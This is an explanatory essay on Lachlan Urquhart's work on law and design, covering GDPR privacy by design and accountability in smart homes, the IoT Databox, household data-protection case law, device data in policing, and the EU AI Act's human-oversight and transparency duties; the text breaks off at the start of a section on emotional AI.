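# Lachlan Urquhart on law and the responsible design of smart and AI systems

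## Why Urquhart treats designers as regulators

Lachlan Urquhart is Senior Lecturer in Technology Law and Human-Computer Interaction at the University of Edinburgh. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems around that use. Urquhart trained in both law and HCI, and holds a law degree from Edinburgh, a master's in information technology law from Strathclyde and a doctorate in computer science from Nottingham. He founded and directs Edinburgh's Regulation and Design (RAD) Lab, which combines technology law, HCI and design research to explore the legal risks of new technologies, according to Design Informatics' page *Regulation and Design Lab*. The University of Edinburgh's profile page, *Dr Lachlan D. Urquhart*, dates two of his books to 2026. In September, Hart published the second edition of *Law, Policy and the Internet*, which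 he edited with the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Catalina Goanta. The survey covers platform liability, copyright and data protection, along with newer subjects such as predictive policing. Urquhart wrote the cybersecurity chapter of the first edition (2018). In November, Cambridge University Press published his monograph *Accountable Design*, on bringing law into human-centred computing.

Urquhart's central claim is that the people who design smart devices and AI systems now do part of the work of regulation and need methods for doing it. The claim goes back to his doctoral thesis, *Towards user centric regulation* (2017), and to papers he wrote with Tom Rodden, the Nottingham computing professor who supervised the thesis with Edwards. "User-centric regulation" was his name for regulation through design that starts from how people use technology.

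### "Code is law" and privacy by design

Lawyers had noticed long before Urquhart that technology can regulate behaviour. The best-known account is by the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. As Urquhart and Rodden (2016) recount in *New Directions in Information Technology Law*, Lessig held that law, social norms, markets and architecture all constrain what a person does. On a computer the architecture is software, hence the slogan "code is law". Digital rights management, for example, uses software locks to stop people copying music or films, rather than threatening a penalty afterwards as a statute would.

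Privacy by design applies the idea to personal data by having engineers build privacy protection into a technology from the start. For years this was only advice. Ontario's privacy commissioner published seven principles for it. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators, recommended it to every company in the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday objects with sensors and network connections. The EU then wrote it into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018.

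Article 25 contains the duty, which Urquhart (2018) explains in *White Noise from the White Goods*. It applies to the data controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must adopt technical and organisational measures that put the data protection principles into effect, both when it chooses its means of processing and during the processing itself. How much it must do depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risk to people's rights. Typical measures include collecting less data, replacing names with pseudonyms early and letting people monitor what happens to their data. The controller must also set defaults so that a system processes only the data it needs for each specific purpose.

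Article 25 of the GDPR does not mention designers. Product makers appear only in the preamble, which says they "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. Urquhart reads the definitions of controller and processing as broad enough to put those who create new technologies at the forefront of compliance. This reading fits a company that collects data through its own product. It is harder to apply to an interface designer employed by that company, who may decide how a consent screen looks but rarely decides why the company wants the data.

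### From users as dots to users at home

Urquhart and Rodden start from the observation that lawmakers who cannot keep pace with new technology hand part of the task of regulating it to the people who build it. In *A Legal Turn in HCI* (2016), a post for his doctoral training centre, the Horizon CDT, Urquhart argued that law therefore has to work prospectively. Designers have to apply rules to products that do not yet exist, whereas judges apply them to things that have already happened.

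Whether this makes designers regulators depends on the definition. Philip Selznick's 1985 definition excludes them because it is limited to sustained control by a public agency with a legislative mandate. Urquhart and Rodden prefer Julia Black's 2002 definition, which covers any "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" towards some standard or goal, intended to produce an identified outcome. This includes the private bodies that set technical standards for the web. They argue that it also includes designers, because design choices shape what a user can do with a system.

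The step is sound for designers who intend to steer behaviour. But Black's definition requires intention, and many default settings have large effects that nobody planned. Urquhart and Rodden also quote a broader definition, from Baldwin and Cave, that counts unintended control as regulation. Under that definition, almost anyone who makes anything is a regulator, so the term distinguishes very little.

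Urquhart and Rodden criticise how existing legal theory treats the people being regulated. Lessig pictures the individual as a passive dot on which his four forces press. Andrew Murray, another scholar of internet law, gave users a more active role, as a community that determines whether a regulatory intervention succeeds. Urquhart and Rodden count this as progress but object that Murray's users are still nodes in a network of social systems. A lawmaker could not use either model to predict what will happen when a family installs a smart lock. For evidence of that, the pair turn to studies of households, such as one in which Ur, Jung and Schechter asked 13 American teenagers and 11 parents about locks and cameras that log who enters and leaves the home. Participants broadly supported the locks for their convenience and safety, but the monitoring could damage trust between parents and children,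 and the teenagers would find ways round it.

Urquhart highlights two methods that HCI researchers use to find such things out. Participatory design involves a system's future users in designing it. It has roots in Scandinavia, where workers helped design the computer systems that would change their jobs. It gives the people affected a voice in regulation, so they can explain, for instance, what withdrawing consent would have to look like in their own home.

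Value-sensitive design is a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for handling values in design. The designer moves back and forth between conceptual questions (which values are at stake, and where do they conflict?), empirical ones (how does the system affect people?) and technical ones. Borning and Muller have criticised the method for treating Western liberal values as universal. In a 2017 conference paper, *Ethical Dimensions of User Centric Regulation*, Urquhart proposes extending it from ethical values to legal ones. This would weaken the criticism, because a legislature has already chosen the values. The designer would still have to balance them, for example by weighing one person's right to erasure against another's freedom of expression.

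The most concrete proposal in the papers with Rodden concerns consent for a smart thermostat. Companies usually obtain consent through a long form contract when the customer first sets up the product, and few customers read it. Urquhart and Rodden rework the process with "trajectories", a framework that Steve Benford and colleagues devised for planning a participant's path through performances and games. It directs the designer to four things:

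- **Time.** The thermostat could ask for renewed consent at moments that mean something to the household, such as the arrival of an energy bill.
- **Actors.** Visitors and outside companies have a part in the data flows as well as the account holder.
- **Space.** A teenager and a parent who disagree about the heating may each want control over the record of which rooms they use.
- **Interface.** A device with little or no screen might beep before it shares data with a third party, and accept a wave of the hand as consent.

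Urquhart and Rodden offer this as a provocation and do not report testing it. More frequent requests could easily add to the fatigue that makes people skip the contracts.

### What thirteen experts said

For his thesis, Urquhart also interviewed thirteen leading UK experts in spring 2016, for an average of 44 minutes each. Six were lawyers, with an average of 14 years' experience, and seven were technologists, with an average of 32. He reported what they said in *White Noise from the White Goods*, identifying them by pseudonyms.

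The lawyers liked privacy by design in principle because it reveals risks while a company can still fix them cheaply. "Campbell", a legal academic, could accept it as one more way of implementing existing legal standards, but he distrusted the idea that technology could replace legal protections. Urquhart notes that this had gone badly with digital rights management.

Several technologists had trouble with the concept itself. "Iain", a professor of interaction design, no longer knew what people meant by privacy, since their habits contradict the values they profess. "Kenneth", an engineer and telecoms executive, doubted that industry understood the phrase at all and wanted someone to explain it separately for cars, cities and homes. "Magnus", a chief technology officer, understood it but objected that telling him to minimise his data "is basically trying to restrict a business model".

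Money was another problem. "Hamish", a security consultant, described start-ups that race to market and promise to fix security in version 2, but never do. "Ewan", a partner in a law firm, said that the founders he met in technology incubators had barely enough money to get by and were thinking about investors, not privacy by design. "Innes", a more junior lawyer, raised a difficulty that money would not solve. In a connected building, the landlord, the tenants and several service providers may all use the same data for their own purposes, which makes it hard to say who the controller is and therefore who owes the duty in Article 25.

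These interviews are more useful for identifying obstacles than for measuring them. The sample is small and senior, the evidence about start-ups comes from their advisers, and the interviews took place two years before the GDPR applied. Urquhart's argument depends on HCI designers, but he lists interaction design as the specialism of only one of the seven technologists, so the interviews provide little evidence of how HCI designers see their new role. To address the obstacles, his thesis includes a deck of privacy cards for designers. From testing the deck, he developed the concept of "regulatory literacy" to describe designers' part in regulation.

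### Legitimacy and competence

Daithí Mac Síthigh, a technology lawyer then at Newcastle University, reviewed the working paper with Rodden warmly in July 2016. In *My Favourite Things*, for the online journal Jotwell, he called its case "avowedly post-Lessig" and found the extension of value-sensitive design to legal values interesting. He thought the turn to participatory design was provocative and "might prove a turn too far for some", given its origins in Scandinavian labour relations and the continuing arguments over the economics of Web 2.0 and the sharing economy. He added that the link to firm legal mandates made the proposals usable even in the short term.

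The doubt deserves more weight than Mac Síthigh gave it. Labour law protected the Scandinavian workers, as Urquhart himself points out, but the buyer of a thermostat has no comparable protection. "Blair", one of the lawyers interviewed, described a customer who has paid £250 for the device and must then accept new terms or stop using it. A manufacturer can invite such customers to a design workshop and still ignore everything they say.

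Urquhart concedes in *Ethical Dimensions of User Centric Regulation* that private designers do not meet the standards of accountability and transparency that apply to the state, so they need some other claim to legitimacy. He argues that their closeness to users provides one. HCI designers study how particular people live with a technology, so they can respond to a regulatory problem in ways that suit the setting, whereas a traditional regulator sees users only as a group. In 2017, an interviewer for the blog Urban Technologies asked him whether the design process needs more democratic control if designers are regulators, since democratic institutions make the law. Urquhart called this "one of the key tensions". He said that translating public standards such as due process was one approach, but that he had been concentrating on what designers' own methods could offer.

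That reply does not answer the objection. Closeness to users gives a designer valuable knowledge, but it doesn't give users any power over the designer. Users cannot appeal against a design decision or find out which of their wishes a manager overruled. Urquhart acknowledges that designers face the competing interests of others, and Magnus's remark about his business model suggests how those conflicts may be resolved. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020), a later paper on an ethics tool for designers, claims more cautiously that HCI specialists "could have some regulatory legitimacy".

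Urquhart acknowledges that most designers do not know the law and need somebody to translate it for them. Even a well-informed designer has limited control, because people use technologies in ways nobody intended. The philosopher Don Ihde gives the example of the claw hammer, which people use to pull nails, to commit violence and to make art. As a remedy, *Ethical Dimensions* borrows from "seamful design", the practice of showing users the gaps in a system, such as a patch of street with no signal, instead of hiding them. It suggests treating legal uncertainty as a gap of this kind. For example, nobody can be sure what explicit consent to the collection of biometric data requires in a street full of sensors. Designers could make that uncertainty visible and work with the people who use the street to develop a mechanism that meets at least the formal legal requirements. This is an attractive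 way to generate options, but it cannot settle what the law means, because a court may later reject a mechanism that every participant liked.

In a 2025 workshop study of content reporting on online platforms, designers knew little about the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs those platforms, but instinctively drew on clarity, fairness and accessibility when they reviewed the reporting tools. Designers can use such instincts to improve a confusing form, but not to work out which information the form has to collect.

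All this supports a narrower role for designers than the word "regulator" suggests. Designers can carry out rules that others make and enforce, and can do it better because they know the users. Campbell was willing to accept roughly this arrangement. The GDPR's accountability principle provides part of the outside check by requiring controllers to demonstrate their compliance, and Urquhart took up that principle in his work on smart homes.

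## Making smart homes answerable to the people who live in them

Ambient domestic computing is technology that works in the background of a home, sensing what people do and responding without waiting for a command. The idea comes from the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who in 1991 imagined computers that would "weave themselves into the fabric of everyday life". Urquhart treats the Internet of Things as the commercial version of this idea. Weiser's aim that people should stop noticing their computers conflicts with data protection law, which works only if people know their data is being collected and so can consent or object.

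### Why home devices strain the law

A smart light bulb has no screen to show a privacy notice on. "Allan", a digital identity specialist whom Urquhart interviewed for his thesis, described how users get fewer controls on smartphones than in web browsers, and how ambient sensors have no interface at all. Companies usually send the notice to a phone instead. "Findlay", a privacy consultant, pointed out that the company then has to know whose phone it is.

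Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific, unambiguous and freely given, and for health data it must also be explicit. Getting such consent is manageable for a fitness band with one wearer, but a building full of cameras and sensors collects data about everyone who enters, and each of them would have to understand and agree.

Even users who try to find out where their data goes may be unable to. In 2016, 25 data protection regulators examined connected devices and found that for 59 per cent, customers got no adequate explanation of how their personal information was collected, used and disclosed, and for 72 per cent, no explanation of how to delete it. Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree (2018) add in *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things* that devices exchange data with one another while nobody is watching, and that most store it on distant cloud servers, often outside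 the EU.

These conditions undermine the rights that the GDPR gives people over their data, including the right to data portability. This right entitles people to receive their data in a machine-readable format and move it to another provider when the company processes the data based on their consent or a contract. It covers data they entered and data that sensors collected, but not what the company inferred. Someone who gives up a learning thermostat could therefore take the record of movements around the home, but not the useful part, the heating schedule the thermostat built from it.

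### What the accountability principle requires

Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree, then all computer science researchers at Nottingham, propose building accountability into the devices. They start from Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that compliance. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines had already made controllers accountable, but did not require them to demonstrate compliance.

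Article 24 widens the duty by requiring controllers to demonstrate that their processing complies with the whole Regulation. Urquhart and colleagues therefore conclude that accountability covers the entire GDPR. The wording supports their conclusion, but it leaves a small company with a very long list of requirements and no indication of where to start.

The GDPR does not specify how data controllers must demonstrate compliance, or to whom. EU regulators preferred to leave this open so that controllers could adapt their measures to each case. Charles Raab, a scholar of privacy policy, compares giving an account to telling a story, and distinguishes three levels of accountability. At the weakest level, an organisation only reports what it did. At the next, people can question the story and offer their own. The strongest adds sanctions for a poor account. Privacy commissioners agreed in the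 Madrid Resolution of 2009 that the audience should include regulators and the people whose data are involved. Urquhart and colleagues think the GDPR's open wording allows for other audiences too.

To make all this usable for developers, they group the GDPR's provisions into seven requirements:

| Requirement | What it asks of the controller | GDPR articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit initial collection | Collect only what a stated purpose needs, and keep it no longer than necessary | 5(1)(b), (c), (e) |
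| 2. Restrict international transfers | Send data outside Europe only to approved countries or under safeguards | 44–47 |
| 3. Respond to control rights | Let people see, correct, restrict, move and erase data, and object to its use | 15–21 |
| 4. Guarantee transparency | Explain processing plainly, keep records, and protect people from purely automated decisions | 12–14, 22, 30 |
| 5. Ensure lawfulness | Have a legal ground, such as valid consent or a contract | 4(11), 5(1)(a), 6–9 |
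| 6. Protect storage and security | Keep data accurate and secure, and report breaches | 5(1)(d), (f), 32–34 |
| 7. Articulate and respond to responsibilities | Assess risks, use codes and certification, appoint a data protection officer where required, and design for data protection | 25, 35, 37, 39–43 |

### How the IoT Databox works

The IoT Databox is a small networked computer that keeps a household's data in the home. Companies that want to use the data send software to the box instead of copying the data to their own servers. One of the paper's examples is an app that helps an insurer to price a home insurance policy. On the Databox it would work as follows:

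1. An energy sensor reports consumption in watts. A driver writes the readings into a store reserved for that sensor, inside its own encrypted container.
2. A resident finds the insurer's app in an app store, which displays user ratings and a risk rating. Sending data out of the home makes the risk rating worse.
3. Before installing the app, the resident completes a "manifest". This gives a short description of the app's purpose, then the information that Article 13 requires, then the full legal terms. The resident chooses which sensors the app may read and how often.
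4. The box converts those choices into machine-readable rules. A component called the arbiter issues access tokens only for the data the resident agreed to, and the box logs every query.
5. The app turns the watts into probabilities, from 0 to 1, that the home is occupied at different times of day. It combines these with data from the alarm, the door sensors and the residents' location to produce one score.
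6. The resident can preview the score before it leaves. The insurer receives the score but never the raw readings.

An inspection screen shows the data at each stage, so a resident who doubts the quote can see how the app arrived at it. In Raab's terms, this goes beyond reporting, because residents can question the account. They can also stop the processing immediately, although that may mean losing the service.

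The design helps most with the first requirement, since only results leave the home. It also handles secure storage well, because an attacker would have to break into each container separately. For the seventh requirement, the toolkit for building apps warns developers of legal, technical and social risks as they work.

Other requirements remain partly unmet. Many devices send data to their manufacturer's cloud before the box can intervene, which leaves the resident dependent on the manufacturer's terms. Once a result leaves the box, it may be sent abroad, and the box cannot correct or erase it. A developer with several apps in the same home could also combine their results into a detailed profile. The box accepts only consent as a legal ground, although the GDPR allows others. No software can force a developer to write in plain language. Urquhart and colleagues also had not worked out how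 to detect a breach from the logs.

They match the design to the requirements on paper and report no trial with households. It is unclear whether many people would use it. Companies launched more than one personal data store a week in 2013, yet few people used them, partly because they distrusted keeping personal data in the cloud. Local storage removes that worry, but somebody still has to maintain the box, and companies have to give up raw data that many hope to reuse.

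Smart bathroom scales that weigh someone every morning can detect rapid weight loss, a possible sign of illness. Urquhart and colleagues imagine that the same person wears a health tracker required by an insurer, and argue that the scales should not share the finding with the tracker unless the person wants them to. On an ordinary home platform, the two devices might exchange it without the person noticing. On a Databox, the insurer's app would have to list the scales as a data source, and the person could refuse that source while still sharing a step count.

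This protection fails if the scales upload every reading to their manufacturer first. If the wearer lets the app use the scales, a sudden change in the app's score could reveal the illness as clearly as the raw weights would. The insurer can also make consent a condition of the policy. "Blair", one of the lawyers in Urquhart's interviews, imagined an insurer that sends its customers a tracker and charges more to those who sit all day. The Databox can record and enforce such a customer's consent, but it can't ensure that the consent is freely given.

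### When residents become data controllers

The scales also weigh anyone else who steps on them, which raises the question of what the owner owes those people. In *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), Urquhart and Jiahong Chen, a technology lawyer then at Nottingham, imagine a son who asks his father to erase compromising footage from the family's camera, and a grandfather who demands to know what his daughter's smart fridge has recorded about his diet. They argue that two trends in European case law make such requests more likely.

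One is the narrowing of the household exemption, which excludes "purely personal or household activity" from the GDPR. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also covered part of a public space, even though he had legitimate reasons to protect his family. In 2019 it applied the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, to cameras in the shared parts of an apartment building. Urquhart and Chen noted in 2020 that the Court had never accepted a claim to the exemption.

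The other trend is that joint control has broadened. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court held that a website with a Facebook "Like" button shared responsibility with Facebook for the data the button collected, whether or not the two companies had an agreement. Urquhart and Chen compare this to a smart home, where the resident switches on a system that the manufacturer designed to collect data. If the use is purely domestic, only the manufacturer is responsible. Otherwise both are, and the resident may have to inform guests and find a legal ground for processing their data.

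If a homeowner can read the temperature of a guest room through a thermostat company's server, the household exemption frees the homeowner from any duty to inform the guest. Urquhart and Chen could not say whether that duty then disappears or passes to the company.

Urquhart and Chen's argument is stronger for neighbours and passers-by than for relatives. The camera cases depended on filming beyond the private home, whereas a fridge's record of what a grandfather eats stays in the kitchen unless somebody sends it elsewhere. Urquhart and Chen accept that courts will have to decide case by case. Silvia De Conca's *Between a rock and a hard place* (2020), which examined the same rulings, also found that the definition of joint control could extend to the owners of smart speakers. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English county court applied data protection law to a homeowner's security cameras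 in a dispute between neighbours. *Home is where the heart is* (2023), a later study of the exemption, still describes the Court of Justice's reading as very narrow. None of this establishes that an ordinary resident owes GDPR duties to a relative over a device that records only inside the home.

Chen, Edwards and colleagues argue in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes* that the case law could also discourage people from protecting themselves. Their examples are the Databox and Defence Against Dark Artefacts (DADA), a research project whose system monitors a home network for devices that send data to unexpected places, which requires collecting data about everybody's devices. A resident who installs either system may therefore become a joint controller, a role that a neighbour who does nothing about security avoids. The Court has said that joint controllers need not be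 equally responsible, but Chen and colleagues think this only eases the problem.

### Who should secure the home

A resident who is a controller must take "technical and organisational measures" to keep data secure. Companies do this with audits, training and written records. Urquhart and Chen doubt that such methods suit a family, asking "will a partner be auditing the quality of their spouse's password?" They look instead to security tools for the home, including two prototypes. IoT Sentinel identifies vulnerable devices and isolates them automatically. Aretha lets people set firewall rules in plain language. Its users struggled to judge which internet addresses were safe to block, but having the device in the living room prompted households to discuss privacy instead of leaving it to one person.

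Urquhart and Chen would place much of the burden on manufacturers, which have the skills and can build the tools into their products. They argue that these companies' accountability should include giving residents usable ways to comply, such as accounts designed for several occupants. Under the regulators' guidelines, joint controllers would instead show compliance through a contract or other legal act. Horizon (2020), the Nottingham research institute to which both men belonged, questioned how that could work for residents, who have no realistic way to negotiate a contract with a company like Amazon.

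Manufacturers have had little reason to help. For *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things rather than fundamental security* (2021), Chen and Urquhart interviewed a new group of 13 experts in late 2019 and identified technical, legal and organisational barriers to making devices usably secure. Insecure devices also endanger people outside the home, because attackers can combine thousands of them to overwhelm hospitals or power grids. The UK government had published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines, and by 2021 it planned to make three compulsory: no default passwords, a way to report vulnerabilities, and software updates. The rules that took effect in April 2024 are weaker on updates, because they require manufacturers to publish how long they will supply security updates but set no minimum period.

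### Invisible witnesses

The police may be able to obtain data that a household cannot easily inspect. In *Policing the smart home* (2022), Urquhart, Diana Miranda and Lena Podoletz call home devices "invisible witnesses" because people stop noticing them while they continue to record. The paper combines criminology and forensics with research on computing in the home.

They collect press reports of investigations in the United States and Europe. After a killing in Connecticut in 2015, the victim's Fitbit showed her moving roughly an hour after the time of death given by the only witness. In Greece in 2021, a murdered woman's smartwatch, the couple's home surveillance system and her partner's phone together disproved his story of a robbery. In these cases, investigators had other evidence to compare with the device data.

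An Arkansas case from 2015 is less reassuring. Police found a man dead in a hot tub and obtained data from a smart water meter. The data showed that the house had used 140 gallons in a couple of hours, when the occupants normally used no more than 10 gallons an hour. The police inferred that somebody had washed down the scene. Urquhart and colleagues say the devices helped solve the murder, but prosecutors dropped the charge in 2017.

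They also explain why such evidence can mislead. A fingerprint shows that a person touched something, but a meter reading shows only that water flowed, and an investigator has to decide whether that means a crime, a leak or a long bath. Sensors capture fragments of what happens, timestamps can be wrong or faked, and an investigator who already suspects someone may interpret the data to fit that suspicion. When people share a device, the account holder may not be the person who spoke to the smart speaker or opened the door. The examples come from cases in which the data seemed useful, so they don't show how often it points to the wrong person.

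People in the same home also don't have equal control over what it records. Geeng and Roesner, whose study Urquhart uses in both papers, found that the person who wants a device usually installs it and then controls other people's access. In their study, this person was usually a man. Other researchers have documented landlords reading transcripts from smart speakers, a husband monitoring a smart lock, and abusers using devices to track and threaten their partners. Treating whoever manages the device as the data controller gives that person legal duties, but a victim may then have to ask her abuser for her data.

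Urquhart and colleagues suggest that storing data at home could give users more control and lead police to seize devices more often and rely less on cloud companies for evidence. Residents would be more likely to know that the police had taken their data, but they would no longer have a cloud company whose lawyers might contest the demand. A Databox would also be unusually useful to police because it brings together data from many devices and logs each use of that data. Encryption would protect the data only as long as the police could not unlock it.

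Local storage does even less about inequality between occupants, because someone has to administer the Databox. It does provide separate accounts, and a household can require every user to agree before anyone deletes shared data. That setting would prevent a violent partner from deleting the record of an assault, but it would also let that partner stop the victim from deleting the record of her movements.

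## Reading the EU AI Act as a set of design requirements

In 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would place far more detailed design duties on the makers of risky AI systems than Article 25 of the GDPR places on data controllers. In *Legal Provocations for HCI*, Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) explained this draft to HCI researchers and argued that it gave their field a legal role in building AI. Parts of their account are now out of date because the EU adopted a changed version in 2024 and amended it in 2026.

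The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed few requirements on most others. Its main design requirements applied to high-risk systems, which could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system could be classed as high-risk because it was the safety component of a product that already needed an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it was used in a listed field, including hiring, education, public benefits, policing and border control.

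Most of the duties fall on the "provider", typically the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Some providers can assess their own compliance, while others must give an outside assessor access to their training data and, on a reasoned request, their source code. A customer who changes the purpose of a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on these duties, as a university would if it bought a tool for marking exams and began using it to select applicants.

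### Trust as the management of risk

In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. This definition covers values from human dignity to resistance against hackers, and a designer may find that two of them conflict. Urquhart and colleagues argue that the draft Act used a narrower idea, in which a provider makes a system trustworthy by managing the risks it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. The law determines what this involves, whatever the provider thinks. They expected the change to affect "ethics washing", in which companies sign up to principles to avoid regulation.

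The narrower definition gives designers something they can check, but they could satisfy it and still build a system that people should not trust. Urquhart and colleagues concede this, describing the duties as "basically good engineering practices" and warning that a provider could follow them all and still violate people's rights. The adopted Act addresses part of the problem by requiring some deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, to assess its impact on fundamental rights, but by then the provider has usually finished the design.

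### The five design duties

Data quality comes first in the paper because biased data can lead to discrimination. Training and testing data must represent the people and setting the system will deal with, and designers must look for gaps and biases before they build the model. The draft Act also required the data to be free of errors, a standard few large data sets meet, but the adopted Act requires this only as far as possible.

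Designers must then test the system before it goes on sale, against performance measures they set in advance. The tests have to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Urquhart and colleagues call this clause a "significant provocation", because designers have to think beyond what they built the system to do and consider attackers who corrupt the training data or craft inputs that fool the model. Urquhart and colleagues also see the underlying software as a possible source of risk, citing a study which found that Caffe, a popular machine learning framework, depended on more than 130 other libraries.

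Risk management continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider must eliminate risks where it can, reduce those it cannot eliminate, and tell users about the rest. In doing so, it must consider what users are likely to know and the environment they work in, both of which HCI researchers already study.

The system has to record events automatically while it runs, which helps the provider find problems after sale. Urquhart and colleagues suggest that fieldwork could also help with this monitoring. They cite a study of an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, whose performance depended on the clinics' workflow, infrastructure and culture. A log might show that readings failed, but somebody would probably have to visit the clinic to find out why.

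The provider must document all this and be able to show on demand that it complies, much as the GDPR's accountability principle requires of data controllers. But the draft made providers answerable only to regulators and official assessors. It gave residents no equivalent of the Databox's inspection screen.

Human oversight is the fifth duty, and the paper's main argument concerns what it requires of an interface.

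### Why an explanation is not enough

Computer scientists had spent several years trying to make AI systems explain their decisions, partly because they read the GDPR as giving people a right to an explanation. Some developed "counterfactual" explanations, which might tell a rejected borrower what income would have changed the decision. Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right. Crabtree, Urquhart and Chen had written a 2019 paper on the subject, *Right to an explanation considered harmful*.

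Article 13 of the draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Urquhart and colleagues argue that designers should read this requirement, which looked like another instruction to explain, together with Article 14, on human oversight. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise harm. Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to interpret the output, and also to ignore it, reverse it and stop the system. Urquhart and colleagues conclude that "action not explanation is imperative", since on this reading people need to interpret an output so that they can decide what to do about it.

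Urquhart and colleagues use "action" to cover the user's wider job as well as operating the machine. A nurse or a border guard using an AI system has to prevent harm while working with the deadlines, colleagues and rules of that job. The designer therefore has to understand the work as well as the model. The paper gives HCI researchers a leading role because they learn about work by observing people doing it and building prototypes with them. It also cites a 2020 study of how organisations used explanation methods, which found that mostly only engineers used them, to debug and improve their own models.

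A hiring system shows the difference. Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank 200 applicants for a clerical job. The system proposes rejecting everyone below 40th place, and a recruiter has to confirm the list. The applicant in 143rd place has twelve years' experience and a two-year gap in employment. A screen designed only to explain would tell the recruiter that the gap lowered the score. The recruiter might think this unfair, but could do nothing except confirm the list. A screen designed around the five abilities in Article 14 might work like this:

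| What the recruiter must be able to do | What the screen could provide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong | A warning that tests found lower accuracy for people with career breaks, and an alert when many of them rank low |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | For a sample of applications, no rank until the recruiter has recorded a judgement |
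| Interpret the output correctly | The main reasons for the rank, next to the original application |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that moves the applicant to the shortlist without a manager's approval |
| Interrupt the system | A control that holds every rejection letter and returns the applications to staff |

Even this screen depends on conditions at the hospital. If the recruiter has one hour for 200 applications, the button will go unused and holding the letters will achieve little. The button will also go unused if a manager questions every override. A designer would have to study the hospital to learn this, as Urquhart and colleagues recommend. But the recruiter also needs the explanation, because without the reasons for the rank, little would distinguish this applicant from the other 159 on the rejection list. The paper does give explanation a role, and its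 slogan slightly overstates the contrast.

Good controls do not guarantee that anyone catches mistakes. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and *Legal Provocations* interprets the law without testing how well people carry out that oversight. The hospital could test this by planting wrongly ranked applications and counting how many the recruiter catches. The result would be better evidence of oversight than a list of the screen's features.

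### How the adopted Act compares

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), keeps the provisions the argument relies on. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, high-risk systems must still have interface tools that let people oversee them effectively. The draft's expectation that overseers "fully understand" a system became "properly understand" in the final text. Oversight measures must now suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which brings the law closer to the paper's emphasis on the setting.

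The stop button must also halt the system "in a safe state". This is harder to design, because stopping can itself cause harm. If the recruiter stops the hiring system after half the letters have gone out, some applicants will have lost their chance while others are reconsidered.

The final wording on transparency only partly supports the paper. Under *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, the instructions for a high-risk system must always describe the oversight measures, but need to describe features that explain its output only "where applicable", which fits the view that action matters more than explanation. However, Article 13 links transparency to all the relevant duties of providers and deployers, not only oversight. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in its guide to the Act that deployers must also tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, and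 must inform workers and their representatives before introducing it at work.

The final Act replaced the draft's word "user" with "deployer", as Lilian Edwards had recommended. The definition still excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, so a family has no formal oversight role in its own home. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) make home devices less likely to count as high-risk. An AI function that serves only convenience is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A product also does not become high-risk just because it needs an outside check for radio interference. As a result, the high-risk duties probably do not apply to many of the connected devices in Urquhart's earlier work.

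Urquhart and colleagues wrote that the draft AI Act gave citizens no rights, but lawmakers later added one in Article 86 of the final Act. This right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's listed fields. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

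The applicant in 143rd place has no override button, so an explanation may be the only way to start a challenge. "Action not explanation" is therefore good advice for the recruiter's screen but not for the hospital's letter to the applicant. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right and the new one covers only high-risk systems.

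### Duties that do not yet apply

As of December 2026, the high-risk design duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply to systems in the listed fields from August 2026, but the amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products.

One reason was a shortage of technical standards, which turn the Act's general language into detailed specifications. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. Designers still have no official standard for how much oversight is enough.

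Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid changing an old interface, even if a redesign would help the people who oversee the system.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful whether the rejected applicant could rely on the right before then.

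### Emotional AI

The law has changed more on emotional AI, which infers emotions or states of mind from faces, voices, bodies or behaviour. Many of these systems use facial coding, which matches facial movements to a few basic emotions such as anger or fear. Researchers have long disputed whether faces reveal emotions so directly.

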